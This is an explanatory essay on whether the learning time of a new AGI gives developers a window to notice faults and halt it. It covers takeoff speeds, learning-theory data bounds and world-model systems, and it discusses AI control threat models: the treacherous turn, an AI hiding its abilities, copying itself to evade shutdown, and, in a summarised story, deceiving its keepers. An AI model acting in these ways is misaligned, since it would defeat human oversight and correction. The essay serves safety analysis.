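# How long AI systems must learn before they can redesign themselves, and how much time developers have to stop them

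## What is the argument that learning time gives developers a chance to intervene?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks, including tasks that are new to it. Some researchers worry that such a system could redesign itself, become far more capable than its developers, and act in ways they did not intend and could no longer prevent. One old reply is that developers would have time to intervene. A new general agent starts out ignorant, and must learn about its surroundings and its own workings before it can competently rewrite its code. That learning takes data and time, and meanwhile its developers can see what is wrong with it and switch it off.

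The reply relies on a few terms. A *world model* is whatever a system uses internally to predict what will happen in its surroundings, including the results of its own actions. A person who moves a glass back from the edge of a table is using one to predict that an elbow could knock it off and break it. A *self-model* is a system's knowledge of its own body or code, abilities, situation and likely behaviour. Someone who writes names down because he knows he forgets them is using his self-model.

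In *self-modification*, a system changes its own code, weights (the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network), tools or training process, or builds a successor. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) uses the term more narrowly, for changes that bring no improvement, such as a computer virus scrambling its own code to evade detection software. It uses "self-improvement" for programs that tune themselves, usually with gains that soon shrink. In its example, a program that speeds up other programs might make itself 20% more efficient on the first pass and 3% on the second, and gain nothing after a few more. Recursive self-improvement, the kind that worries people, would require a program that also improves its ability to improve itself.

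A *seed AI* is an early system able to begin improving itself. LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits the term to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and defines it as a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. *Pretraining* is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict a large amount of recorded text, images or video. Phone keyboards learn to suggest your next word in much the same way, from far less material.

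### The baby in the laboratory

The clearest statement of the argument is in *Safe Baby AGI*, a short 2015 paper by Bieger, Thórisson and Wang. The paper responds to a proposal that researchers should slow or stop work on AGI until theorists can guarantee its safety, for which it cites Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2014 survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. Bieger and colleagues think that no such guarantee is possible. A general system has to cope with surroundings that its designers did not foresee, so its behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design, and nobody can predict that behaviour from the design alone. If they are right, the only way to find out whether a system is safe is to run it and watch it. That is sensible only if there is a period when the running system is worth watching but not yet dangerous. Most of the paper argues that there is such a period.

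The argument starts from the premise that thinking takes energy, hardware and time, all of which are scarce. Thinking well also takes relevant knowledge, which no system can acquire instantly. Even with the right data, a system has time to draw only some of the endlessly many possible inferences, so it will make mistakes. Programmers can't avoid this by writing an adult's knowledge, or even a child's, into the system, because doing so "borders on the impossible". The first AGI will therefore begin in a baby-like state, with no experience and only the resources and knowledge its developers allow it.

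To become a threat, an early-stage system would need more or better hardware, software, knowledge or skill. Developers can try to limit all of these by confining the system, keeping it in a virtual world, resetting it or monitoring it. Bieger and colleagues argue that such a system could not charm its keepers or hide how clever it was, which is the usual objection to these controls when the system is a superior intelligence. They think it should not be difficult to detect an early-stage system radically improving itself, gathering resources or learning about warfare. A system that wanted to overpower humanity would have to plan covertly, and even gathering information on the subject might give it away. They add that even the most extravagant predictions do not have an AI going from relatively harmless to existentially threatening in a single step. They see "an opportunity to intervene" between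 the steps, and say developers should let the system develop only as far as they are comfortable with.

This is plausible, but the paper offers no experiment to support it and doesn't estimate how long the infancy lasts. "Not instantaneously" could mean twenty years or an afternoon. One of the paper's own examples shows how abruptly things might change. Once a system can both read and access the internet, it could take in vast amounts of knowledge, if its hardware and software allow.

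The claim about single steps is also weaker than it looks. Sotala and Yampolskiy list three ways in which AGIs might rapidly become far more numerous or intelligent. A conceptual breakthrough might let them run on much less hardware, they might use fast computers to develop still faster ones, or they might cross a threshold of intelligence beyond which they improve their own software more and more quickly. None of these is literally one step, but lower hardware requirements could turn one tolerable system into thousands without any of them learning anything new, and developers may get little warning before a system crosses the threshold.

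### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) described a well-known precursor to the baby. He wanted a machine that could pass for a human being in written conversation. He reckoned that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and that at this rate sixty people would need fifty years to write the whole program, provided they discarded none of their work. He suggested that it would be quicker to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and guessed that educating the program would take about as much work as educating a human child.

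That guess is an early form of the claim that learning is slow, though Turing also saw how a teacher might speed it up. When a pupil learns only from rewards and punishments, the amount of information it receives cannot exceed their number. If the teacher can also give it orders in a language, the pupil will need far fewer rewards and punishments.

Turing was not writing about safety, but one of his remarks is hard to reconcile with how others later used his idea. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, though still able to some extent to predict what it will do. He expected this to be most true in the later stages of education. A developer can therefore observe a machine's entire education and still not know much about the machine that results.

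### Four premises

Taken apart, the argument needs four things to be true.

1. A system must have an accurate world model and self-model before it can competently redesign itself.
2. Building those models takes a long time.
3. While the system is building them, its faults show.
4. Developers can notice the faults, decide what to do and halt the system in the time they have.

The argument that learning time gives developers a chance to intervene assumes that a system needs an accurate model of itself before it can improve itself. Bieger and colleagues never state this requirement explicitly, saying only that a baby-level system would not be capable of much. Without the requirement, the system's ignorance would protect nobody, because a program might improve its own code by trial and error, keeping whatever changes raised its score without knowing why they worked. Yampolskiy quotes Marvin Minsky,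 one of the founders of AI research, who wrote in 1966 of a machine that improves "both itself and its model of itself". Minsky's phrase links self-improvement with self-knowledge but leaves open which has to come first.

Slow learning gives developers a chance to intervene only if it is slow compared with how long they take to respond. A day is a long time for a computer to spend learning, but it is too short for a committee to act. Developers also need to see something go wrong during that time. Opinions differ on whether to expect a "sordid stumble", in which an AI reveals bad values before it has learned to hide them, or a "treacherous turn", in which it behaves well while weak and acts on different goals once it is strong.

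The last premise is mostly about people. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that automated systems have already sometimes done harm before a human supervisor could react, as when automated trading contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. They expect people to have fewer opportunities to intervene in time as machines become more autonomous.

Apart from the need for an accurate model, these requirements are matters of degree, and they trade off against one another. A short learning period is enough for developers who can halt a system within an hour, but those who take months to agree on a decision need a long one, with faults that appear near the start.

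### Takeoff

The best-known scale comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It classifies the *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, by how long it lasts. As summarised in the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The labels are not standard. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count anything on a scale of months, weeks or days as fast, so a six-month takeoff is moderate for Bostrom and fast for them.

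Bostrom thinks that in a slow takeoff, people could try one policy after another and train new experts as they went. In a moderate takeoff, they could use the laws, institutions and security tools they already had, but would have little chance to build new ones. In a fast takeoff, they might not notice anything unusual until it was too late, and could take a simple action at most, probably one planned beforehand. A few hours is too little time for people to notice an odd result, check that it is real, convince colleagues and weigh the consequences of a false alarm.

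Even *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay that argues against a fast takeoff, grants that one would leave effectively no time for existing technologies or institutions to hold the system in check. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly warns that very rapid AI progress would raise ethical and political problems that society will, by default, lack the time to address through extended deliberation and slow trial and error.

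Bostrom's reason for expecting a moderate or fast takeoff is a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects this effort to rise steeply after the "crossover", the point at which the system starts to contribute most of the effort itself. The reading guide lays this out as a ten-step argument, though its author doubts that the argument holds. According to the guide, the most controversial step is the claim that strong progress before the crossover will either become explosive by itself or bring the system close to the crossover.

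Bostrom imagines a system that understands what it reads about as well as a ten-year-old but reads enormously faster. Within a few weeks it masters a great library and knows more than any human being. A comment beneath the reading guide asks why such a system would not already have read most of the internet while learning to read. This is a good objection to the sudden jump, but it also weakens the argument for calm, because a system that reads the internet on its way to human-level ability would already be well informed when it got there. Its baby-like phase may have ended while it was still too weak for anyone to learn much from its faults.

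### The oversight window

Developers can intervene only during the *oversight window*, the time between when they could first notice a fault and when they can no longer stop the system. Takeoff speed does not determine how long this window lasts. It may open long before takeoff begins, if a fault is visible early in training. It may also close before takeoff is over, since a system doesn't have to be far beyond human ability for developers to be unable to stop it. For example, a copy running on a computer that nobody knows about might be enough to keep them from shutting it down.

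Against the window stands the *response time*, which is the time developers need to notice the fault, decide what to do and halt the system. With $W$ for the length of the window, a halt can succeed only if

$$T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{stop}} < W$$

Meeting this condition does not guarantee a halt. Developers with weeks to spare may still misread the fault, or decide to carry on.

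As an invented example, suppose that a system is beyond its developers' control after 100 days of learning, and that its fault first becomes visible on day 70. The developers then have 30 days to intervene. If they take 12 days to notice the fault, 5 to decide what to do and 1 to shut everything down, they halt the system on day 88, 12 days before they would lose control.

If the system learns twice as fast while the developers work at the same pace, the fault becomes visible on day 35 and control ends on day 50, leaving a window of 15 days. The developers would halt the system on day 53, three days too late. An instantaneous off switch would save only one of those three days. To succeed without speeding up anything else, the developers would have to notice the fault in under 9 days instead of 12.

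If the learning time instead stays at 100 days but the fault surfaces on day 90 rather than day 70, the window is 10 days and the developers are eight days late, even though the system took as long to learn as it did when they caught the fault in time.

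## How much data does a general agent need in theory?

The argument that developers will have time to intervene assumes that a new agent must build a world model, and that this takes a long time. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks disputed the need for one, proposing that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again at any moment has less need to remember or predict, and Brooks thought all intelligent behaviour could grow out of repeated sensing and acting. If he was right, an agent could become capable without the slow learning that the argument assumes.

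### Must a capable agent have a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that contradicts Brooks for a large class of agents. Researchers now use "world model" very loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) gives examples ranging from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use the term more narrowly to mean a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another.

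The theorem concerns an agent in a world with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. In each state it chooses an action, and fixed probabilities determine which state comes next. It can eventually get from any state to any other. People can give it goals, such as reaching a particular state, and can chain several goals in order or offer alternatives. The number of goals in the longest chain is the *depth*. The agent's *regret*, written $\delta$, measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. An agent with a regret of 0.2 succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible agent would.

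The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose, as an invented example, that a warehouse robot gets up an icy ramp on 70% of its tries. An investigator who has never seen the ramp can estimate this rate by offering the robot a choice between two goals. It can press a red button and then get up the ramp at most 60 times in 100 tries, or press a blue button and then get up it more than 60 times. A competent robot presses blue, because more than 60 successes are much likelier than 60 or fewer. The investigator repeats the offer with higher thresholds until the robot switches to red, which happens somewhere near 70. That switching point is an estimate of the robot's success rate. The investigator only needs to see which button the robot presses, so the robot never has to go near the ramp.

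Doing the same for every state, action and outcome yields a complete world model. If $P$ is the true probability of an outcome, $\hat{P}$ the investigator's estimate and $n$ the greatest depth at which the agent is competent, the error satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the ramp, a perfect agent at depth 101 gives an estimate within about 6 percentage points of the truth. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one gives an estimate within 20 points at that depth, but within 2 points at depth 10,001. So even a poor performer must have an accurate model if it has any real success with very long goals. Over thousands of tries, one of the two options will almost certainly succeed and the other will almost certainly fail, unless the threshold is very close to the truth, so the agent has to pick the right one.

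The formula also allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. If an accident happens once in a thousand tries, the permitted error for a perfect agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the accident's actual probability. Such an agent may not know that the accident can happen. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals concern only the next step can act optimally without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities, so Brooks could still be right about such agents.

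To test the method, they built a random world of 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on recordings of random movement through it. Agents trained on longer recordings could handle deeper goals, and the models extracted from them were more accurate, with the average error shrinking roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about regret, but the extracted models were still good on average. These results are encouraging, though the test world was tiny.

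The original proof left out agents that see only part of their surroundings and agents that choose partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to both. The extension covers agents that randomise only if their regret is below one half, and the models an investigator can extract from them are less accurate. Cifuentes also showed that the theorem holds for agents competent at far fewer goals than it originally required.

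Even the extended theorem leaves gaps relevant to learning time. It proves that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It covers how the agent models its surroundings, but not how it comes to model itself. It also doesn't establish how long the learning takes or where the information has to come from. The agents in the experiment learned from recordings and never chose an action during training. Still, Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. They also conclude that where nobody can supply such a model, the agent will have to learn on the job, no faster than its surroundings respond. The length of that learning period therefore depends on how much data the model requires.

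### The optimistic bound: learning by watching

The most favourable answer comes from a prediction method Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. A learner sees a stream of 0s and 1s and estimates the probability of each next bit. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the stream. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program starts with 1/1,024. Programs that predict badly lose weight as the bits arrive, and the learner's estimate is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

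This learner makes remarkably few errors. Let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. The learner's error on each bit is the difference between its probability and the true one. As Hutter explains in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, the expected squares of these errors, added up over an endless stream, satisfy

$$\text{total expected squared error} < \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K$$

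apart from a constant that depends on the choice of programming language. The reason is that the right program is on the list from the start, with a weight of about $2^{-K}$. Whatever stream arrives, the learner therefore gives it at least $2^{-K}$ times the probability that the right program gives it. Each bad prediction uses up part of that factor, and there are only $K$ halvings to use up. Converting this allowance into squared errors produces the $\ln 2 / 2$.

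For an environment whose shortest program is 1,000,000 bits (125 kilobytes) long, the limit on total squared error is about 347,000. If a bit is certain to be 1 and the learner gives it a probability of one half, the squared error is 0.25. The learner could therefore make guesses this uninformed for at most about 1.4 million steps. At a million bits a second, which is slower than most video calls, those steps would take 1.4 seconds. Bieger and colleagues were right that nothing learns instantaneously, but the theoretical minimum is too short to be reassuring.

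The bound limits the total error but not when the errors happen, so the 1.4 seconds is not a forecast. Suppose an environment sends a trillion zeros and then starts on a complicated pattern. A program can express "wait for a trillion zeros" in very few bits, so the delay hardly affects $K$. The learner will predict almost perfectly for a trillion steps and then make most of its errors. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) point out in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that a method covering every computable environment can't come with a useful guarantee for any particular step. Simpler problems do allow one, such as estimating how often a biased coin lands heads, where a hundred times as many tosses typically makes the estimate ten times as accurate.

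A low total of squared errors also doesn't mean few wrong guesses if the world is partly random. Even an ideal predictor that knew the true probabilities would often guess wrong. Hutter's results limit how many more wrong guesses Solomonoff's predictor makes than the ideal one. If the ideal predictor makes a billion wrong guesses and $K$ is 1,000,000, Solomonoff's makes at most about 38 million more, or roughly 4%.

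Nobody can run the method exactly. Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. To weigh the hypotheses exactly, the learner would have to know which programs these are, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell. Programmers can only approximate the method, and the bound does not apply to their approximations.

Still, the theory shows how a head start helps. Chernov and colleagues consider a stream of identical copies of one photograph. A random 512-by-512-pixel colour image takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the original bound allows millions of errors, even though any sensible learner would predict the rest after a few copies. Their improved bound depends on how many bits it takes to describe the environment to someone who has already seen the earlier data, plus a small term for the amount of that data. After the first photograph,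 hardly anything remains to be learned. Similarly, an agent's remaining infancy depends on what it still doesn't know, which may be very little even if the world is complicated.

### The pessimistic bound: learning by acting

Solomonoff's learner sees the right answer after every prediction, but an agent that has to act sees only the result of the action it took and must guess what its other options would have led to. This can make learning enormously slower.

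If a lock has 20 on-off switches and opens for only one combination, that combination contains 20 bits of information. Someone who watches the owner open the lock learns it in 20 observations, one for each switch, while someone who has to guess it from the 1,048,576 possibilities needs about half a million tries on average.

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data a general agent needs. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial, strengthening behaviour that earns reward. *Sample complexity* is the number of observations or trials a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy. They measure it by counting the steps on which the agent's expected future reward is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best it could get. They give the agent a list of $N$ candidate environments, one of which is the real one. A reward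 one step later is worth only $\gamma$ times as much to the agent, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ it looks about 10 steps ahead.

Their algorithm looks for two candidates that disagree strongly about how well some course of action would go. It follows that course for a while, compares the reward with what each candidate predicted, and eventually strikes out candidates that keep getting it wrong. When the remaining candidates roughly agree about every course of action worth considering, it stops experimenting and takes the best one. With high probability, the number of steps on which it falls short is at most of the order of

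$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}$$

multiplied by some constants and logarithms. The trials needed therefore grow almost in proportion to the number of candidates.

In general, no algorithm can do much better. Lattimore and colleagues prove this with a world that amounts to a row of $N$ levers, one of which gives slightly more reward than the others. The best lever is different in each candidate environment. Pulling one lever reveals almost nothing about the rest, so the agent has to try each one often enough to tell a small advantage from luck.

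If the candidates are all the programs of a given length, each extra bit doubles their number. At $K = 20$, Solomonoff's bound allows a total squared error of about 7. The agent that has to act must tell apart 1,048,576 candidates. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula gives about 100 billion steps, even without its constants and logarithms. The first bound counts squared errors and the second counts steps, so their ratio means little, but the difference in how they grow matters. Going from 20 bits to 21 adds about 0.35 to the bound for watching and doubles the bound for acting.

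If the list contains every computable environment, no finite bound exists, because for any strategy an agent might follow, some environment on the list will make it go wrong again and again. Sample complexity can also make an agent look better than it is. An agent that jumps into an inescapable pit makes only one mistake by this measure, because no later action could improve its situation. Lattimore and colleagues call this a failure of the criterion. Real agents also can't always learn by trial and error, because some errors prevent any further learning.

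### What structure and prior knowledge save

The pessimistic bound assumes that learning about one possibility says almost nothing about the others. Most worlds are kinder than that. In a finite decision process, the kind of world that Richens and colleagues studied with rewards added, the agent can learn about each state and action separately and combine the results. For an agent with a simulator that lets it test any action in any state, the standard bound has the form

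$$\frac{S \times A}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions, again leaving out constants and logarithms. A 10-by-10 grid with 4 actions has 400 combinations of state and action. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ as before, this gives about 40 million trials.

That is a lot for a small grid, but treating every possible grid as a separate candidate would give a far larger number. Even if each action in a given state always led to the same place, there would be $100^{400}$ possible grids, a 1 followed by 800 zeros. An agent with the simulator could identify the right one in 400 trials by testing each action once in each state, because each test rules out 99% of the remaining grids. Lattimore and colleagues make the same point about their own result, which gives a bound that grows exponentially with the number of states when the true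 growth is at most quadratic.

Realistic worlds have too many states to visit. A robot with 20 sensors, each with 10 possible readings, has $10^{20}$ states. With 4 actions, the formula gives $4 \times 10^{25}$ trials, which would take more than a billion years at a billion trials a second. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with Policy Space Generalization* (Mou, Wen and Chen, 2020) notes that this dependence on the number of states and actions is unavoidable for a learner that cannot generalise from one state to another.

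They then show how much prior knowledge can help. If the learner knows in advance that the best way to behave belongs to a certain family, the number of trials it needs grows in proportion to the family's "eluder dimension", however many states there are. This dimension is roughly the number of situations in which the learner could still be surprised by the right action after seeing the right action in others. For example, a robot that knows that the right response to an obstacle is the same in every room doesn't have to relearn it in each one. Their main result requires a simulator, and somebody has to supply the knowledge of the family.

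Learning theory's estimates for the same world range from seconds to longer than the age of the universe, depending on what the learner knows beforehand and whether it watches or acts. The theory therefore doesn't give a single figure for how long an AI must learn. A system that has read the internet has, in effect, watched millions of people open locks, and doesn't need to repeat the trials they have described. It would still have to experiment where nobody has tried anything, or where people tried and left no record. Researchers can measure how much time reading saves existing systems.

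### Can thinking replace observation?

A sufficiently intelligent system might also need less data because it makes better use of it. The best-known argument for this is Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story set in a world where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second. After a month and a half, people have received about 4.2 million bits, which form something like a picture. They have ten years to analyse it before the next one arrives. By the third picture, they have a fairly good theory of the physics of the universe the pictures come from.

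The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright. People learn how the senders think, persuade them to grant access to the senders' internet, and order parts for tiny machines from the senders' laboratories. The project takes half a billion years for the humans, but only three days pass for the senders between their first conversation with people and the end, and they never suspect anything. The humans represent the AI. They have very little data, but so much time to think between observations that their keepers' oversight is worthless.

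Yudkowsky then claims that in our own universe, a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might not be the favourite hypothesis, but it would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He accepts that finite data limits what anyone can learn, since one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But he thinks people wrongly assume that the limit must be close to what humans achieve. The answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility in a million, and a single webcam frame contains far more than twenty bits.

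In a 2023 reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would consider these theories likely, and argues that the frames contain the wrong kind of information. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times harder. (Titotal's figure for the acceleration caused by the apples' attraction is about ten times too small, but the breeze's effect is still far larger.) A webcam would show the two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract.

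Many other theories would fit the frames. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the superintelligence would have to suppose that an object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view lies off-screen. Titotal also reveals that the apple and the grass in the essay's illustrations are computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

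Probability theory supports this part of the reply. If $A$ and $B$ are rival theories and $D$ is the data, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

When both theories predict the frames equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the data don't change the odds. Neither more intelligence nor more frames of the same kind would help. As titotal points out, a 400-megapixel camera is no better than a cheap one in a pitch-dark room. Physicists measured the gravitational attraction between ordinary objects only after Henry Cavendish built an apparatus for the purpose, with a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts.

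Yudkowsky's wording is more cautious than titotal's reading of it. After three frames, a superintelligence might well write down the equations of general relativity, since mathematicians invent geometries without any data. But general relativity would be one theory on a very long list, and such a list is of little use for building anything. Programs that discover physical laws from data don't settle the matter either. In an early LessWrong discussion, *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a commenter complained that researchers had told one such program to look for conserved quantities, in a situation they had picked because conserved quantities would be useful there. Another commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, agreed that the program did not support his claim and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

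The falling-apple claim is therefore wrong if it means that a superintelligence could learn how gravity works from three frames. But the story is right about the broader point that humans are not close to the limit of what can be learned from data, and that a system thinking much faster than people could learn a great deal from each observation. Titotal concedes that any real AGI would have far more data than the one with the webcam, and could read Einstein's work.

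*Contra EY*, a 2022 essay on LessWrong, responds to Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI orders proteins by email and uses them to build microscopic machines that kill everyone. The essay argues that even a superintelligence would need a lot of trial and error to get such a plan right, and would depend on people to carry out the trials. The Wright brothers needed 4 years to build a successful aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. It took 36 years to get from the first synthetic messenger RNA to a mass-produced vaccine based on it. Even an established chip factory needs 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished chips. The essay predicts that an AGI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people.

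It's hard to dispute that some trials are needed, but it doesn't follow that they would take 30 years. The historical delays include waiting for money, better materials and people to take an interest, and an AI might avoid much of this. The essay's examples show how much prior knowledge helps. Moderna made the first batch of its COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, because researchers had already done most of the trial and error.

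AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the obvious example of computation replacing experiments. The essay answers that the version available at the time gave only one stable shape for each protein and couldn't handle groups of proteins or the smaller molecules that attach to them. Later versions can handle both, so this part of the answer is out of date. But AlphaFold couldn't have saved people a great many new experiments without learning from well over a hundred thousand structures that scientists had already worked out in laboratories.

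Trial and error is thus an obstacle to an AI building something new in the physical world, especially something unlike anything people have built before. It is a much smaller obstacle to self-modification. A system that edits its own code already has the code it needs to test, and can test it without a factory, shipping or human labor. Some changes would require an expensive training run, but the system can try many others in seconds and undo the ones that fail.

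## How fast do existing systems learn to model the world?

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing 21 million games against itself. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out that a professional who plays five games a day would need 11,500 years to play as many. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, lists AlphaZero's training time as one day.

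These figures measure different things. The 21 million games are the amount of data. The 11,500 years are simulated experience, or how long the same events would take at the speed people live through them. The one day is clock time. Developers have only the clock time in which to stop a system, so even if it needs a huge amount of data or experience, they have little time if a computer can get through it in a day.

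Amounts of training data are also hard to compare. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts words for language models, images for vision models and timesteps for game-playing models, so its figures can be compared directly only within one field.

### Learning by acting

Programs that learn by trial and error used to need an enormous number of trials. DQN, an earlier DeepMind program, learned Atari games from the picture on the screen, but it needed about 925 hours of play for each game. Ye and colleagues cut this to two hours with EfficientZero. The human testers used for comparison also had two hours to practise. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the testers score 100%, EfficientZero's median score over 26 games was 109%, compared with 96% for DQN.

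EfficientZero's speed depends on its world model. The program learns to predict what follows each possible move, and uses these predictions to test sequences of moves before choosing one. MuZero, which it builds on, trained its world model only on rewards and its own estimates, which carry little information. Ye and colleagues added a comparison between each predicted screen, in compressed form, and the screen that actually appeared. When they removed this comparison, the median score fell from 109% to 34%.

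EfficientZero beat the human testers at 14 of the 26 games, but its results were uneven. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, it scored 414 against their 30. In Private Eye, a detective game in which points are rare, it scored 97 against their 69,571. A successor, *EfficientZero V2* (2024), also handles continuous movements such as those of robot joints. It did much better than its rival Dreamer 3 when data were scarce, but its lead over other programs shrank as they all got more data.

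Unlike a game, a robot can't run faster than real time. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, laid a four-legged robot on its back and let it learn without a simulator or any examples to copy. It rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up 20 minutes later and could walk after about an hour. The researchers then started knocking it over with a pole, and within 10 minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. A robot arm that had to find balls in a camera image and move them from one bin to another took 8 hours to reach 2.5 balls a minute, which was close to what people managed with a joystick.

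The walking robot got much more than an hour of practice. While it moved, a computer trained a world model on the recordings so far, and trained the robot's behaviour on movements that the model predicted. A typical batch held about 16,000 predicted sequences of 16 steps each, or about three and a half hours of movement at the robot's rate of 20 motor commands a second.

The robot needed only an hour, but it learned only one skill, and it had help. Wu and colleagues designed its reward in stages, first for being upright, then for the position of its legs, and finally for moving forward at the right speed. They also picked it up when it reached the end of the training area.

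### Learning by watching

In the game Minecraft, players dig up blocks and turn them into tools. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, and then make one of iron. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer 3, an AI system that learned to do this entirely from its own play. Every Dreamer 3 agent in the experiment found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at the game's 20 steps a second. Experienced human players, who have also had practice, take about 20 minutes.

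In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, including their keystrokes and mouse movements. Dreamer 4 never played the real game during training. It first learned to predict how the picture would change, then to imitate the players and recognise when they had achieved something. Finally, it practised inside its own predictions.

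The researchers tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real Minecraft game, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron one in 29%. It found a diamond in only 0.7%, but reaching a diamond takes a person about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 had never acted in the real game before these tests. An earlier program, VPT, learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, about 100 times as much data, and rarely got further than making sticks.

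Hafner and colleagues also tested how many of the recorded actions the world model needed. They trained versions of the model on all the video but left out the keystrokes and mouse movements for most of it. They scored how well each version predicted the effects of actions, with 0% for a version that saw no actions and 100% for one that saw them all. With 100 hours of actions, the model scored 85% on one measure of image quality and 100% on another. With 10 hours, it scored 53% and 75%.

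In a further test, the model was trained with records of players' key presses only from the game's main world, which has forests and oceans. For the other two worlds, one of them full of lava, it had only video. It still scored 76% and 80% in those worlds, so it could largely predict what a key press would do there.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, did something similar with real robots. Their system, built mainly at Meta, first learned from more than a million hours (about 114 years) of internet video. It had to fill in missing parts of each video in a compressed form that leaves out unpredictable details, such as the position of every blade of grass. It then used less than 62 hours of recordings from other people's robots, including failed attempts, to learn how a robot arm's movements change what the camera sees.

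The finished system controlled robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. It picked up a cup and put it in the intended place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. Octo, a rival system that learned by imitation and started from more than a million recordings of robots, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box.

V-JEPA 2 thus trained on about 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data, but never on the arms it was to control. It was still clumsy. It took 16 seconds to plan each movement and needed pictures of the intermediate stages, and the researchers had to try several camera positions to find one that worked. Its predictions also became less accurate the further ahead they went.

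An AI system can train on 114 years of video in far less than 114 years. Assran and colleagues estimate that training their largest model on long, high-resolution clips throughout would have taken one chip about 60 years. They used short, low-resolution clips for most of the training, which cut this by a factor of 8.4, to about 7 years. If 500 chips could share the work evenly, they would finish in about five days.

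Developers made bolder claims in 2026. *Zero-WAM* (2026), which describes a robot system that learns from videos of people, cites a paper on a system called HOST that, according to the paper's title, learns skills "in seconds from a single human video". That figure may cover only the last stage of training. Counting V-JEPA 2's training the same way would include its last 62 hours of data but leave out the million hours before them.

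These results fit the theory, in which an agent that must learn everything by acting may need vastly more data than one that can watch. Existing systems can learn most of a world model by watching, and then need to act only a little to connect it to a particular body or set of controls.

### Three months of reading

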